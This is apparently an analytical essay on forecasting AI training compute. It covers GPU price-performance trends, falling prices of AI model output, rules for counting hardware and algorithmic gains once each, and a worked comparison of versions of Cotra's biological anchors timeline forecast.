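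One commenter, a former chip designer, checked the claim against Wikipedia's price list. Price-performance rose a hundredfold in about six years to 2003, in nine years to 2012 and in eleven years to 2023. Growth on this list slowed, whereas a double exponential predicts that it would speed up. However, AI Impacts distrusted the list. The essay's author replied to other critics that prices can fall through cheaper manufacturing as well as faster chips, and another commenter added that scarcity had inflated NVIDIA's margins. Both points are fair, but falling margins can lower prices only once. The evidence since 2005 favours a constant rate over an accelerating one, and a forecaster who adopts Kurzweil's curve should treat it as a bet that a new kind of hardware will arrive soon.

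### Three slopes over twenty years

Small differences in doubling time compound. The table extrapolates three published slopes from 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, roughly what a $30,000 H100 provides at peak FP16 speed over four years. The last two columns show the price of a 10³⁰-FLOP training run at peak speed and the time needed to reach a requirement 28 doublings away, which is 20 years in the running example.

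| Slope | Doubling time (years) | Gain in 20 years | FLOP per dollar after 20 years | Price of 10³⁰ FLOP | Wait for 28 doublings (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus (2001) | 1.6 | 5,800× | 2.3 × 10²² | $43 million | 17.2 |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2.5 | 256× | 1.0 × 10²¹ | $980 million | 20.0 |
| AI Impacts, PassMark | 3.7 | 42× | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | $5.9 billion | 22.0 |

The fastest slope gives 137 times as much computation per dollar as the slowest. The range within one study is also large. The ends of Epoch AI's interval for the doubling time, 2.24 and 2.72 years, give gains of about 490-fold and 160-fold. Kurzweil's formula implies a gain of about 60 million-fold between 2026 and 2046.

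The waits differ by less than the prices because spending keeps growing and algorithms keep improving in all three rows. The date when a developer could afford a run therefore varies by five years, while the cost of a run in 2046 varies by more than a hundredfold.

### Ceilings

None of these slopes can continue forever. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest and another technology to take over. Nagy and colleagues point out that a hyperbola must break down before it reaches infinity, and cite an economic limit that may come sooner. Jurvetson estimated in 2004 that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years. At that rate, a factory would cost about a hundred times as much after 20 years.

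Energy sets a firmer limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. That is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Another commenter on the forum essay argues that a practical machine needs at least 100*kT*, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, to keep random heat from flipping its bits.

An H100 draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the datacenter's power, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹² joules per FP16 operation. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity pays for 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Without better energy efficiency, FLOP per dollar could rise only about sevenfold even if chips were free. With a 2.5-year doubling time, it would reach that limit in seven years.

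If each FP16 operation erases 1,000 bits, which is only a rough guess, energy use per operation could fall about 3,700-fold from the H100's level before reaching a practical floor of 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. At today's electricity price, that floor limits price-performance to around 10²³ FLOP per dollar. Kurzweil's formula would reach this ceiling in about 12 years, Nordhaus's slope in 24, Epoch AI's in 37 and the PassMark slope in 54. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might get past the ceiling, but it needs more operations and more space.

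Progress in silicon could stop well before it reaches physical limits. The former chip designer read one Epoch AI projection as implying a plateau in the 2030s, though he expected a slowdown instead. If hardware in the running example stopped improving after ten years, developers would still meet a requirement 10 doublings away in 7.1 years, before the plateau. A requirement 28 doublings away would take 24 years instead of 20, because the last 14 doublings would come from spending and algorithms alone.

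## Pricing AI output, and counting each gain once

The series discussed so far all measure the price of arithmetic. An analyst can instead price what the arithmetic produces, such as answers to exam questions. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and correctly answered 33% of GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 cost $0.12 per million tokens and scored 53%. The price of a GPT-4-level score fell about 300-fold in 21 months, while FLOP per dollar at most doubled.

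Cheaper chips explain little of the fall in the price of AI output. Smaller models, better training data, better software and thinner margins also contributed, and a compute forecast already includes some of those gains in its term for algorithmic progress.

### The cheapest model at a given score

The 300-fold example comes from Epoch AI, whose price series runs to early 2025. Epoch AI picks a benchmark and a target score, then goes through models in order of release and keeps each one that reaches the score at a lower price than every earlier model. It fits a line to the logarithms of those prices. Each price is an average of the prices for input tokens (the user's text) and output tokens (the model's reply), weighted three to one.

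| Benchmark | Score to beat | First price | Last price | Fitted fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68% | $2.00, March 2023 | $0.07, October 2024 | 9-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 33% | $37.50, March 2023 | $0.12, December 2024 | 40-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 53% | $7.50, May 2024 | $0.12, December 2024 | about 900-fold |

Across six benchmarks, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold line runs through only four models, the minimum Epoch AI accepts, all released within seven months. Phi 4 is the last point on both GPQA lines, so one cheap model has a large effect on each. The 33% line is also weak because guessing among GPQA's four options scores 25%, and GPT-4 was not far above that.

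The estimated rate of price decline also depends on the period measured. When Epoch AI dropped data from before 2024, the median rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Epoch AI also notes that developers may accidentally train models on benchmark questions or tune them to the tests, which would make capability look cheaper than it is.

### Cost per answer

A price per token can mislead when models use different numbers of tokens. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so a cheap token can be part of an expensive answer. Epoch AI left these models out for that reason. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, included them by pricing a complete run of each benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price that any provider charged between April 2024 and November 2025, then fitted:

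**ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × date**

The logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Fall in cost per year | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
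| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified is wide enough to include a price rise. The rate of decline also depends on the score level. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching a given score fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the best models got bigger and reasoned for longer.

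Gundlach and colleagues then tried to isolate algorithmic progress by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should keep margins thin. For those models, costs fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Removing hardware gains of about 30% a year left a roughly 3-fold annual decline, which they attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include better data.

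Their hardware step contains a small error. They multiplied by 0.7, as if cost had fallen 30% a year, but the Epoch AI page they used reports that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which is a 23% fall in cost. Dividing by 1.3 gives 3.5-fold for GPQA Diamond instead of 3.2-fold.

The choice of hardware series matters about as much. With the 49% growth in Epoch AI's sales-weighted series, the remainder would be 3.1-fold. The total is 2.2 doublings a year with either series, provided both numbers come from the same split. A forecaster who pairs the 3.5-fold remainder with the 49% hardware rate counts about 0.2 doublings a year twice. In the running example, with 3.5-fold as the algorithmic term, this error makes the forecast date three months too early.

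The estimate of competition's effect is even less certain. Comparing all models with open-weight ones suggests that shrinking margins cut costs 1.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5-fold on AIME. The two groups' intervals overlap on both benchmarks, so the true effect could be zero.

### Averages over the whole market

Most customers don't buy the cheapest model that passes a threshold, and a price index has to cover the others too. Zhu built a hedonic index, which uses a regression to hold quality constant, from 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. The measure of quality is a single capability number for each model, estimated from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks:

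**logit(score) = *a* × (capability − *d*) + error**

Here *d* is a benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The index comes from a regression of log price on capability, with a separate effect for each month.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell about 40% a year (0.51 in natural logarithms, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%). An index that followed each model's own price fell only 7% a year. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models arriving at similar prices, much as happened with Intel's processors and NVIDIA's chips. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

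The result depends heavily on a few benchmarks. Zhu used ten of them to link older models to newer ones, and could test nine for signs of contamination, meaning that models had seen the questions during training. Six gave suspicious results. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998), but it slowed the index under all three of the methods Zhu tried for handling uncertainty in the capability estimates:

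| Treatment of uncertainty in capability | Fall per year, all ten linking benchmarks | Fall per year, six suspects removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu's planned method | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) |
| Correction for measurement error | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) |
| No correction | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) |

The figures are in logarithms, with percentages in brackets. In the last row, one standard deviation of capability typically added 1.00 to a model's log price with all ten benchmarks and 0.48 without the suspect ones. The models on sale improved by about 1.5 standard deviations over the 18 months in both cases, so the same improvement was worth about half as much without those benchmarks. This kind of index depends on the distances between models, which can differ between two scales that rank the models in the same order. Without the suspect benchmarks, the interval for the planned method runs from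 a 55% yearly fall to a 19% rise.

Zhu's first version, published in August 2026, reported a faster fall of 0.73 a year. The November revision dropped the August data because the apparent price cut that month came from using live web pages instead of the archived ones used for every other month. Zhu also withdrew a result on the price per completed task, because its token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and could not show how usage had changed.

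The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes an index with a similar purpose. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, found that quality-adjusted prices fell about 80% in two years. Zhu gives the period as March 2023 to January 2025, which implies a fall of 58% a year (0.88 in logarithms). That index covers image and audio models as well as text models. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts the fall for text models alone at nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about half each year. The OECD warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so the cost of using AI may be rising even as token prices fall.

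OECD's *AIKoD data* describes an adjustment for reasoning models, which bill for tokens the user never sees. The adjustment multiplies the output price by the ratio of final tokens to all billed tokens. If a model bills four tokens for every one it displays, this gives a quarter of the listed price, when the result should be four times the listed price. This is probably a mistake in the description, but anyone who rebuilds the index from it should invert the ratio.

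### Why these series cannot replace FLOP per dollar

The price of a task breaks down as follows:

**price of a task = markup × operations needed ÷ (peak FLOP per dollar × utilisation)**

The algorithmic-progress term in the effective-compute identity already accounts for changes in the number of operations needed. A forecaster who keeps that term and uses the fall in AI prices as the hardware trend therefore counts algorithmic improvements twice. The hardware trend then also includes any change in the seller's markup, which is the price divided by the computing cost.

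The table shows how far this mistake moves the running example, where the correct hardware trend gives a wait of 7.1 years.

| Series used by mistake as the hardware trend | Fall per year | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same models followed over time | 1.07-fold | 9.1 |
| Zhu, hedonic, suspects removed | 1.4-fold | 6.7 |
| Zhu, hedonic, all benchmarks | 1.7-fold | 5.8 |
| OECD, text models | 2.0-fold | 4.9 |
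| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI, median | 50-fold | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI, fastest | 900-fold | 0.9 |

Removing the algorithmic term from the forecast would not fix this, because all of these series measure the cost of *running* a model, while the identity needs the cost of *training* one. The two can diverge widely, mainly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model reaches an old score cheaply, but only because someone has already paid to train the large one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, argues that distillation explains most of the 3-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues found.

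Estimates based on training computation have the same problem if they measure how quickly followers catch up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training computation needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about 3-fold a year in earlier research. Using 60-fold as the algorithmic term would cut the example's wait to 1.5 years. That rate may suit a forecast of when a second developer will match the first, but it is too fast for forecasting a system nobody has built, because developers would have no stronger model to learn from.

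A price that combines all the gains is right for other purposes. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, want the price of AI in the national accounts to include every improvement, whether it comes from chips, software or data. A business deciding whether to automate a task also has no reason to separate these sources.

### A ledger of gains

The price formula also shows how to classify each gain. A gain counts as hardware progress if it raises peak FLOP per dollar, as higher utilisation if it raises the share of peak speed that becomes useful work, and as algorithmic progress if it cuts the number of operations needed.

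| Gain | What changes | Where to enter it |
|---|---|---|
| New chip, same number format | Peak operations per dollar | Hardware |
| Training in FP8 instead of FP16 | Peak operations per dollar | Hardware, once |
| Lower chip margin | Price of the chip | Hardware, once |
| Better kernels (the programs that run each operation on a chip) | Share of peak speed achieved | Utilisation |
| Attention designs that need less memory | Mostly the share of peak speed achieved | Utilisation |
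| Mixture-of-experts models | Operations per token | Algorithms, with any lost speed under utilisation |
| Better training data, distillation | Operations needed to reach a score | Algorithms |
| Lower markup on AI services | Price to the customer | Nowhere in a training forecast |

Low-precision training in FP8 gives more operations per dollar, so it counts as a hardware gain. Developers may reasonably describe it as algorithmic progress, because getting a model to train well in FP8 takes algorithmic research. Any extra operations that FP8 training needs count as an algorithmic loss.

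**Better kernels.** FlashAttention, a kernel that moves less data to and from memory, made some training jobs up to three times faster without changing the mathematics. Such gains are limited because utilisation can't exceed 100%. Much of the work also only restores utilisation lost when clusters grow. In the 2026 essay's example, a developer's utilisation falls from 60% to 40% after it buys more chips, and engineers then bring it back to 60%. Counting that repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would make the running example's date five months too early. The essay suggests that company estimates of algorithmic progress may include such gains, but describes this as the view of an outsider who has never trained language models.

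The same essay estimates that mixture-of-experts models cut operations about twofold, or perhaps threefold for DeepSeek-V3, but lower utilisation can offset some of this saving. If a design halves the operations but utilisation drops from 40% to 30%, the overall gain is 1.5-fold, and a forecast that counts only the twofold algorithmic saving overstates progress.

Chips can improve in ways that peak speed doesn't measure. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecast of how many AI systems companies can run should count the remaining 1.8-fold gain as utilisation. A training forecast should exclude it unless there is evidence that training sped up too.

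Some algorithmic gains also depend on how much computation a developer uses. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of the measured progress since 2018 may therefore come from using the Transformer at larger scales. This still counts as algorithmic progress, but a forecast in which spending levels off should also assume that algorithmic progress slows.

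The fall in the cost of training GPT-2 shows how the columns combine. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the model in 2019, and nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, now matches it for $73. The 2026 essay splits this 600-fold fall into 6-fold from hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software optimisation and 8-fold from better data. Rental prices support the hardware figure. Google rented out a TPU v3 board rated at 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour, and nanochat's H100s cost about $3 an hour each, so peak FLOP per rental dollar rose 6.2-fold. The other three factors are guesses that happen to multiply to the right total. A forecaster who treated all 600-fold as algorithmic progress and then added a hardware trend would put the example's date about eleven months too early.

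### An FP8 gain entered twice

Suppose a developer switches from FP16 to FP8, its chips run twice as fast, and the model comes out just as good.

| | FP16 run | FP8 run |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $5 million |
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |

A developer may announce that a new training method has halved the cost of its models, when the method performs the same number of operations in FP8. The algorithmic gain is zero because the number of operations hasn't changed. If a forecaster records a twofold algorithmic gain and also updates the hardware series to the chip's FP8 speed, the same gain is counted twice, and effective compute appears to rise fourfold instead of twofold.

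Under the level rule, counting the gain once moves the running example from 7.1 to 6.4 years. Counting it twice gives 5.7 years, about eight and a half months too early.

The error is larger if the switch happened during the five years of data used to estimate both growth rates. One doubling over five years adds 0.2 doublings a year to the hardware rate and another 0.2 to the algorithmic rate, raising the total from 1.4 to 1.8. The slope rule gives an error of 7.1 × 0.4 ÷ 1.8 = 1.6 years. A little over half of that comes from extending a one-time gain into the future, and the rest from counting it twice. For a requirement 20 doublings away, the date would be 3.2 years too early.

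Measuring algorithmic progress in FLOP instead of dollars removes most of the risk of counting a gain twice, but not all of it. If analysts estimate a run's FLOP from chip-time and use the FP16 peak for a run that was mostly in FP8, they count only half the operations. The model then seems to have needed half the computation it actually used, and the FP8 gain is counted again as algorithmic progress. Analysts can avoid this by counting operations from the model's parameters and training tokens, because that count is the same in either format.

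## A worked case: three versions of the biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra published her biological anchors forecast in 2020 and revised it in 2022. In 2023, researchers produced a third version by putting tournament forecasters' answers into her public spreadsheet. The median date for transformative AI was 2050 in the first version, 2040 in the second and about 2090 in the third. The value for FLOP per dollar in 2025 also varied almost tenfold between versions, mostly because of different choices about chips, prices and utilisation.

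### The 2020 report

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She estimated how much computation a developer would need to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, using six comparisons with biology:

- The lifetime anchor uses the computation a human brain performs during childhood.
- The evolution anchor uses all the computation that evolution performed, starting from the first animals with neurons.
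- Three neural network anchors set the model's size from the brain's computation and use scaling laws to estimate the training data. They assume short, medium or long "horizons", meaning how much computation the model needs to produce one useful data point.
- The genome anchor sets the number of parameters from the size of the human genome and assumes a long horizon.

The weighted mixture runs from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP and gives the most weight (30%) to the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra then forecast when a developer could afford that much computation. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that FLOP per dollar had a ceiling of 10²⁴. At that pace, hardware would reach the ceiling in about 2078. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by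 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her overall median, which also drew on her wider judgement, was 2050.

The 2.5-year halving time was a compromise. Effective FLOP per dollar had doubled only every three to four years between 2008 and 2018, and Cotra thought this slowdown probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But Moore's law had given doubling times of one to two years for much longer and through several changes of technology, so she did not want to project one decade's slow growth over the next five decades. A technical adviser also told her that NVIDIA's A100 improved on the V100 by enough to suggest a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

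She also expected chips specialised for deep learning to bring a one-time gain of about sixfold. A factor of three would come from devoting less of each chip to moving data, and a factor of two from 8-bit arithmetic. She thought optical computing or another new technology might later raise the plateau.

Cotra warned that her hardware numbers were the least robust in the report, calling them "the most likely to be knowably mistaken". She had not read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts, and she trusted the forecast only until about 2040.

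### Three measurement changes in 2022

In August 2022 Cotra concluded that her starting value for FLOP per dollar was almost ten times too low. She had originally used 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, which doubles twice to reach 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. The 2020 figure can be roughly reconstructed from the V100, which performs 125 trillion FP16 operations a second, or 4.5 × 10¹⁷ an hour. At the rent she used, about $1 an hour, and a utilisation of one third, a dollar buys 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

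She changed the chip, the price and the utilisation. The last column applies the level rule (divide the logarithm of the error by total growth) to the running example. In that example, spending and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2 years, as in the blank version of her spreadsheet.

| Change | Factor | Doublings | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 instead of V100 | 2 to 3 | 1.3 | 0.9 years earlier |
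| Large buyers' prices instead of cloud rent | 2 to 3 | 1.3 | 0.9 years earlier |
| Utilisation of one half instead of one third | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 years earlier |
| **All three** | **6 to 13.5** | **3.2** | **2.3 years earlier** |

The midpoints multiply to about 9.4 (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5), which raises the 2025 figure to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ after rounding. If only hardware improved, a 9.5-fold rise would take 3.25 doublings of 2.5 years each, or about 8 years.

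Only the A100 correction concerns hardware progress, and it was needed mainly because Cotra had treated the V100, a three-year-old chip released in 2017, as new. Her own trend predicts a gain of about 2.3-fold over those three years, which is within the range she gave for the A100. She kept the 2.5-year halving time because she understood that it had roughly held, though she had not looked into it deeply.

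The price correction makes the compute price consistent with Cotra's spending term, which describes a very large AI developer. Such a company doesn't pay the hourly cloud rate.

### What else moved her median

Cotra listed her reasons for shorter timelines roughly in order of importance, and the hardware correction came last. The main reason was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because that would speed up the rest.

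She also became less sure that a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main reason for expecting long and expensive training. She therefore gave more weight to anchors that require less compute, including a new one based on scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain. Her other reasons were that investment in AI would probably speed up hardware and software research, that deep learning had kept scaling, and that progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected.

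Other developments pointed to later timelines. She thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was a little less likely because technology shares had fallen, and new scaling laws implied that a model of a given size needs more training data than she had assumed. Overall, her probability of transformative AI by 2036 still rose from 15% to 35%.

### The tournament's answers

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Three of the questions overlapped with Cotra's inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of them. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) entered the median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet and left its estimates of the compute requirement unchanged.

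| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Cotra, 2022 | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Halving time of the price (years) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Median date | 2050 | 2040 | about 2090 |

The spreadsheet uses the tournament's FLOP-per-dollar forecast for 2024 as its figure for 2025. With the tournament's numbers, the chance that a developer could afford the computation by 2050 is 20%, compared with about 46% with Cotra's original inputs.

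The superforecasters thought transformative AI by 2070 was much less likely than the forecast behind the 2090 date implies. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability was 3.75%, while Cotra's spreadsheet gives about 35% with their inputs. They would probably have rejected other parts of the model.

The tournament organisers asked for the lowest price of a given amount of computing speed on a widely used processor, and told participants to use a chip's retail price at release. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the gap with Cotra's 2022 figure, because Cotra assumed that big companies pay two to three times less. But the gap is 5.4-fold, so that discount leaves a factor of about two to three unexplained. Cotra's discount was also relative to cloud rental prices, which include the cloud company's costs and profit. Retail purchase prices don't, so the right discount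 for the tournament's question is probably smaller.

The question's description pointed to an outdated Wikipedia list of computing prices. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and that many had relied only on this list and so forecast future prices worse than those already on the market. The list had no dedicated AI hardware such as the H100. A copy kept by AI Impacts ends in October 2017. A forecaster who treated a price from that date as current in autumn 2022 would have missed five years of progress, or a factor of four at a 2.5-year doubling time. An error of that size could account for most of the gap by itself.

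The question also left out improvements specific to AI, such as shorter number formats, which Cotra had included.

The 4.1-year halving time also has a weakness, because no one forecast it directly. Hadshar inferred it from the median answers for 2024 and 2050, which differ by a factor of about 80. If the 2024 answer was too low because of old data, the corrected rate depends on how the forecasters reached their 2050 answer. If they estimated 2050 independently, raising the 2024 level to 4.2 × 10¹⁸, Epoch AI's figure for the best card in 2023, would stretch the halving time to almost seven years. If they multiplied up from the present, the halving time would stay at 4.1 years.

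Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* lists a historical doubling time of 2.32 years for CPUs, from an earlier AI Impacts study. The tournament's rate is closer to Bergal's 4.4 years for FP32 on GPUs, the slowest of her three series.

### Changing only the hardware inputs

The tournament forecasters also expected much less spending than Cotra did. They put the most expensive training run of 2024 at $35 million, with spending doubling every 8.4 years, while Cotra assumed $1 billion in 2025, doubling about every 2.5 years. Hadshar found that spending growth was the largest single source of the difference in dates. Changing only the hardware numbers shows their separate effect.

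A simplified version of the spreadsheet is enough for this:

1. Spending on the largest run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every 2 years until it reaches 1% of US output. That limit is about $260 billion in 2025 and grows 3% a year.
2. Algorithmic progress doubles effective compute every 2 years, up to a thousandfold, the spreadsheet's limit for the medium-horizon anchor.
3. FLOP per dollar starts at 4 × 10¹⁷ and doubles every 2.5 years.

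In 2052, the median year in the 2020 report, these inputs give $580 billion × 7.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar × 1,000, or about 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP. The table uses this as the requirement and shows when a developer could afford it with other inputs.

| Inputs changed from the 2020 version | Date | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2052 | – |
| Cotra's 2022 level, 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2045 | 7 years earlier |
| Tournament level only, 7 × 10¹⁷ | 2050 | 2 years earlier |
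| Tournament halving time only, 4.1 years | 2067 | 15 years later |
| Tournament level and halving time | 2064 | 12 years later |
| Tournament spending only | 2073 | 21 years later |
| All tournament inputs | 2091 | 39 years later |

The last row is a check on the method. Hadshar's full calculation gave about 2090, so the simplification loses little at the median.

The tournament's hardware inputs delay the date by 12 years on their own, and its spending inputs delay it by 21. All of the hardware delay comes from the longer halving time. The tournament's price-performance level came from an outdated list and a question about retail prices, but it was still higher than Cotra's 2020 figure, so it brings the date slightly nearer.

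Cotra's 2022 correction shifts the forecast by seven years in this table but by only 2.3 years in the steady-growth calculation. The difference arises because spending reaches its limit in 2043 and algorithmic progress in 2045, so by the median date hardware is almost the only thing still improving. For a requirement that a developer could meet before 2043, the shift is 2.3 years. This may be why Cotra ranked the correction last. If her other changes alone had brought the median to about 2042, the hardware correction would have accounted for only the last two years or so of the total shift.

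These results depend on how fast algorithms improve. Cotra's halving times for the compute requirement ranged from 2 to 3.5 years across the anchors. With a 3-year halving time, and the requirement recalculated to keep the original date at 2052, the 2022 level moves the date 4 years earlier instead of 7. The tournament's hardware numbers then delay it by 8 or 9 years instead of 12.

### Barnett's objection to point estimates

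Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, criticized Cotra for using a wide distribution for the compute requirement but a single number for each of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. Her final forecast therefore left out her uncertainty about those three. Barnett thought a corrected version would barely narrow the range of dates people already had in mind. His own range before reading the report was very roughly 10 to 100 years.

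He also thought 2.5 years was too fast, citing a slowdown in the growth of supercomputers and a Median Group figure of 3.5 years for the previous decade. That figure is one of two conflicting ones that circulate under the group's name. He gave a 20% chance that the trend would become robustly faster within 20 years and stay so for another 30, and so an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

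In the simplified spreadsheet, a 3.5-year halving time moves the date from 2052 to 2061, while the 1.7-year halving time from Epoch AI's sales data moves it to 2044. Being unsure between those two rates therefore adds 17 years of uncertainty about when a developer could meet this one requirement. Barnett was right that the point estimates hide uncertainty. However, changing the compute requirement by a factor of a little over 200 would also move the date by 17 years, and Cotra's distribution for the requirement spans 26 orders of magnitude.

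Commenters on Barnett's essay raised several points:

- **Uncertainty cuts both ways.** Spreading out the inputs makes very late dates more likely, but it does the same for early ones. One commenter thought Barnett's argument should therefore raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030. The rerun agrees about the direction, since the two halving times move the date 8 years earlier and 9 years later.
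- **AI chips differ from chips in general.** Specialised designs, better networking and shorter number formats could make the price of AI training fall faster than a general GPU trend for perhaps ten years. Cotra's sixfold gain is a version of this argument. A 3.5-year doubling time plus one sixfold gain gives the same FLOP per dollar after about 23 years as a steady 2.5-year doubling time. The two sides therefore disagree less about the 2040s than about the decades after them.
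- **Peak speed is the wrong measure.** The research group EleutherAI had said that the links between chips were its bottleneck when it trained GPT-NeoX-20B, so faster links could raise useful work even if peak speed stalled.
- **Factories are getting too expensive.** Someone in the industry supported Barnett with the observation that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. From a $17 billion factory in 2020, the lines cross around 2080. Others replied that each factory also produces far more, which holds down the cost per chip.

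Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered related criticisms from Barnett in *Replies to Ancient Tweets* on Cold Takes and stood by nearly all his points. He noted that Barnett had not proposed another path for hardware. He also pointed to the report's conservative analysis, which assumes a 3.5-year doubling time, a hardware ceiling only 10,000 times above the level at the time, and other cautious inputs. That analysis still gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Barnett replied that a median right at 2100 barely supports Karnofsky's phrase "this century."

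By December 2022 Barnett had changed his mind about the date. His *Updating my AI timelines* gives a median of about 2047, after allowing for regulation, catastrophes and a 15% chance of being fundamentally wrong. His own forecasting model had produced 2037. His stated reasons for changing his mind were about language models, the returns to scale and how quickly companies might raise training budgets to between $10 billion and $100 billion, not the price of hardware.

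### What a dollar bought by 2025

Hadshar compared the forecasts with a 2023 Epoch AI estimate of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ and found that Cotra's 2022 figure and the tournament's were both already too low, the tournament's by much more. Epoch's estimate was for a gaming card at peak FP32 speed. It suits a question about the lowest retail price of computing, but it is a poor test of Cotra's number, which describes large training runs and includes a utilisation rate.

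Measuring 2025 prices the way each version did is fairer. The purchase figures for Cotra's versions assume FP16 and a four-year chip life.

| Version | What it measured | Forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Rented chip, one-third utilisation | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ (H100 on a one-year contract, October 2025) |
| Cotra, 2022 | New chip at a large buyer's price, half utilisation | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ (GB300 at about $40,000) |
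| Tournament | Lowest retail price, peak speed | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ (gaming card, 2023) |

Cotra's two figures are almost ten times apart, but each was within a factor of two of the price-performance it described. The 2020 figure was about right for a customer renting H100s. When hourly rents passed $3 in 2026, such a customer got almost exactly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar at one-third utilisation. The 2022 figure was right for a company that bought the newest chips and ran them well. The tournament's answer was six times too low even for the question the forecasters were asked.

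The match for the 2022 figure depends on generous assumptions, including counting only the price of the GB300 itself. A Blackwell chip costs $55,000 with its share of a finished datacenter, which lowers the figure to 2.6 × 10¹⁸. At the 13% utilisation that Reflection achieved over the whole Beam run, the figure falls to about 7 × 10¹⁷, which makes Cotra's forecast more than five times too high. Using Google's cost for its own TPUs would raise the figure. Even where the level was right, the forecast as a whole ran late because Cotra underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, as Astral Codex Ten reports.

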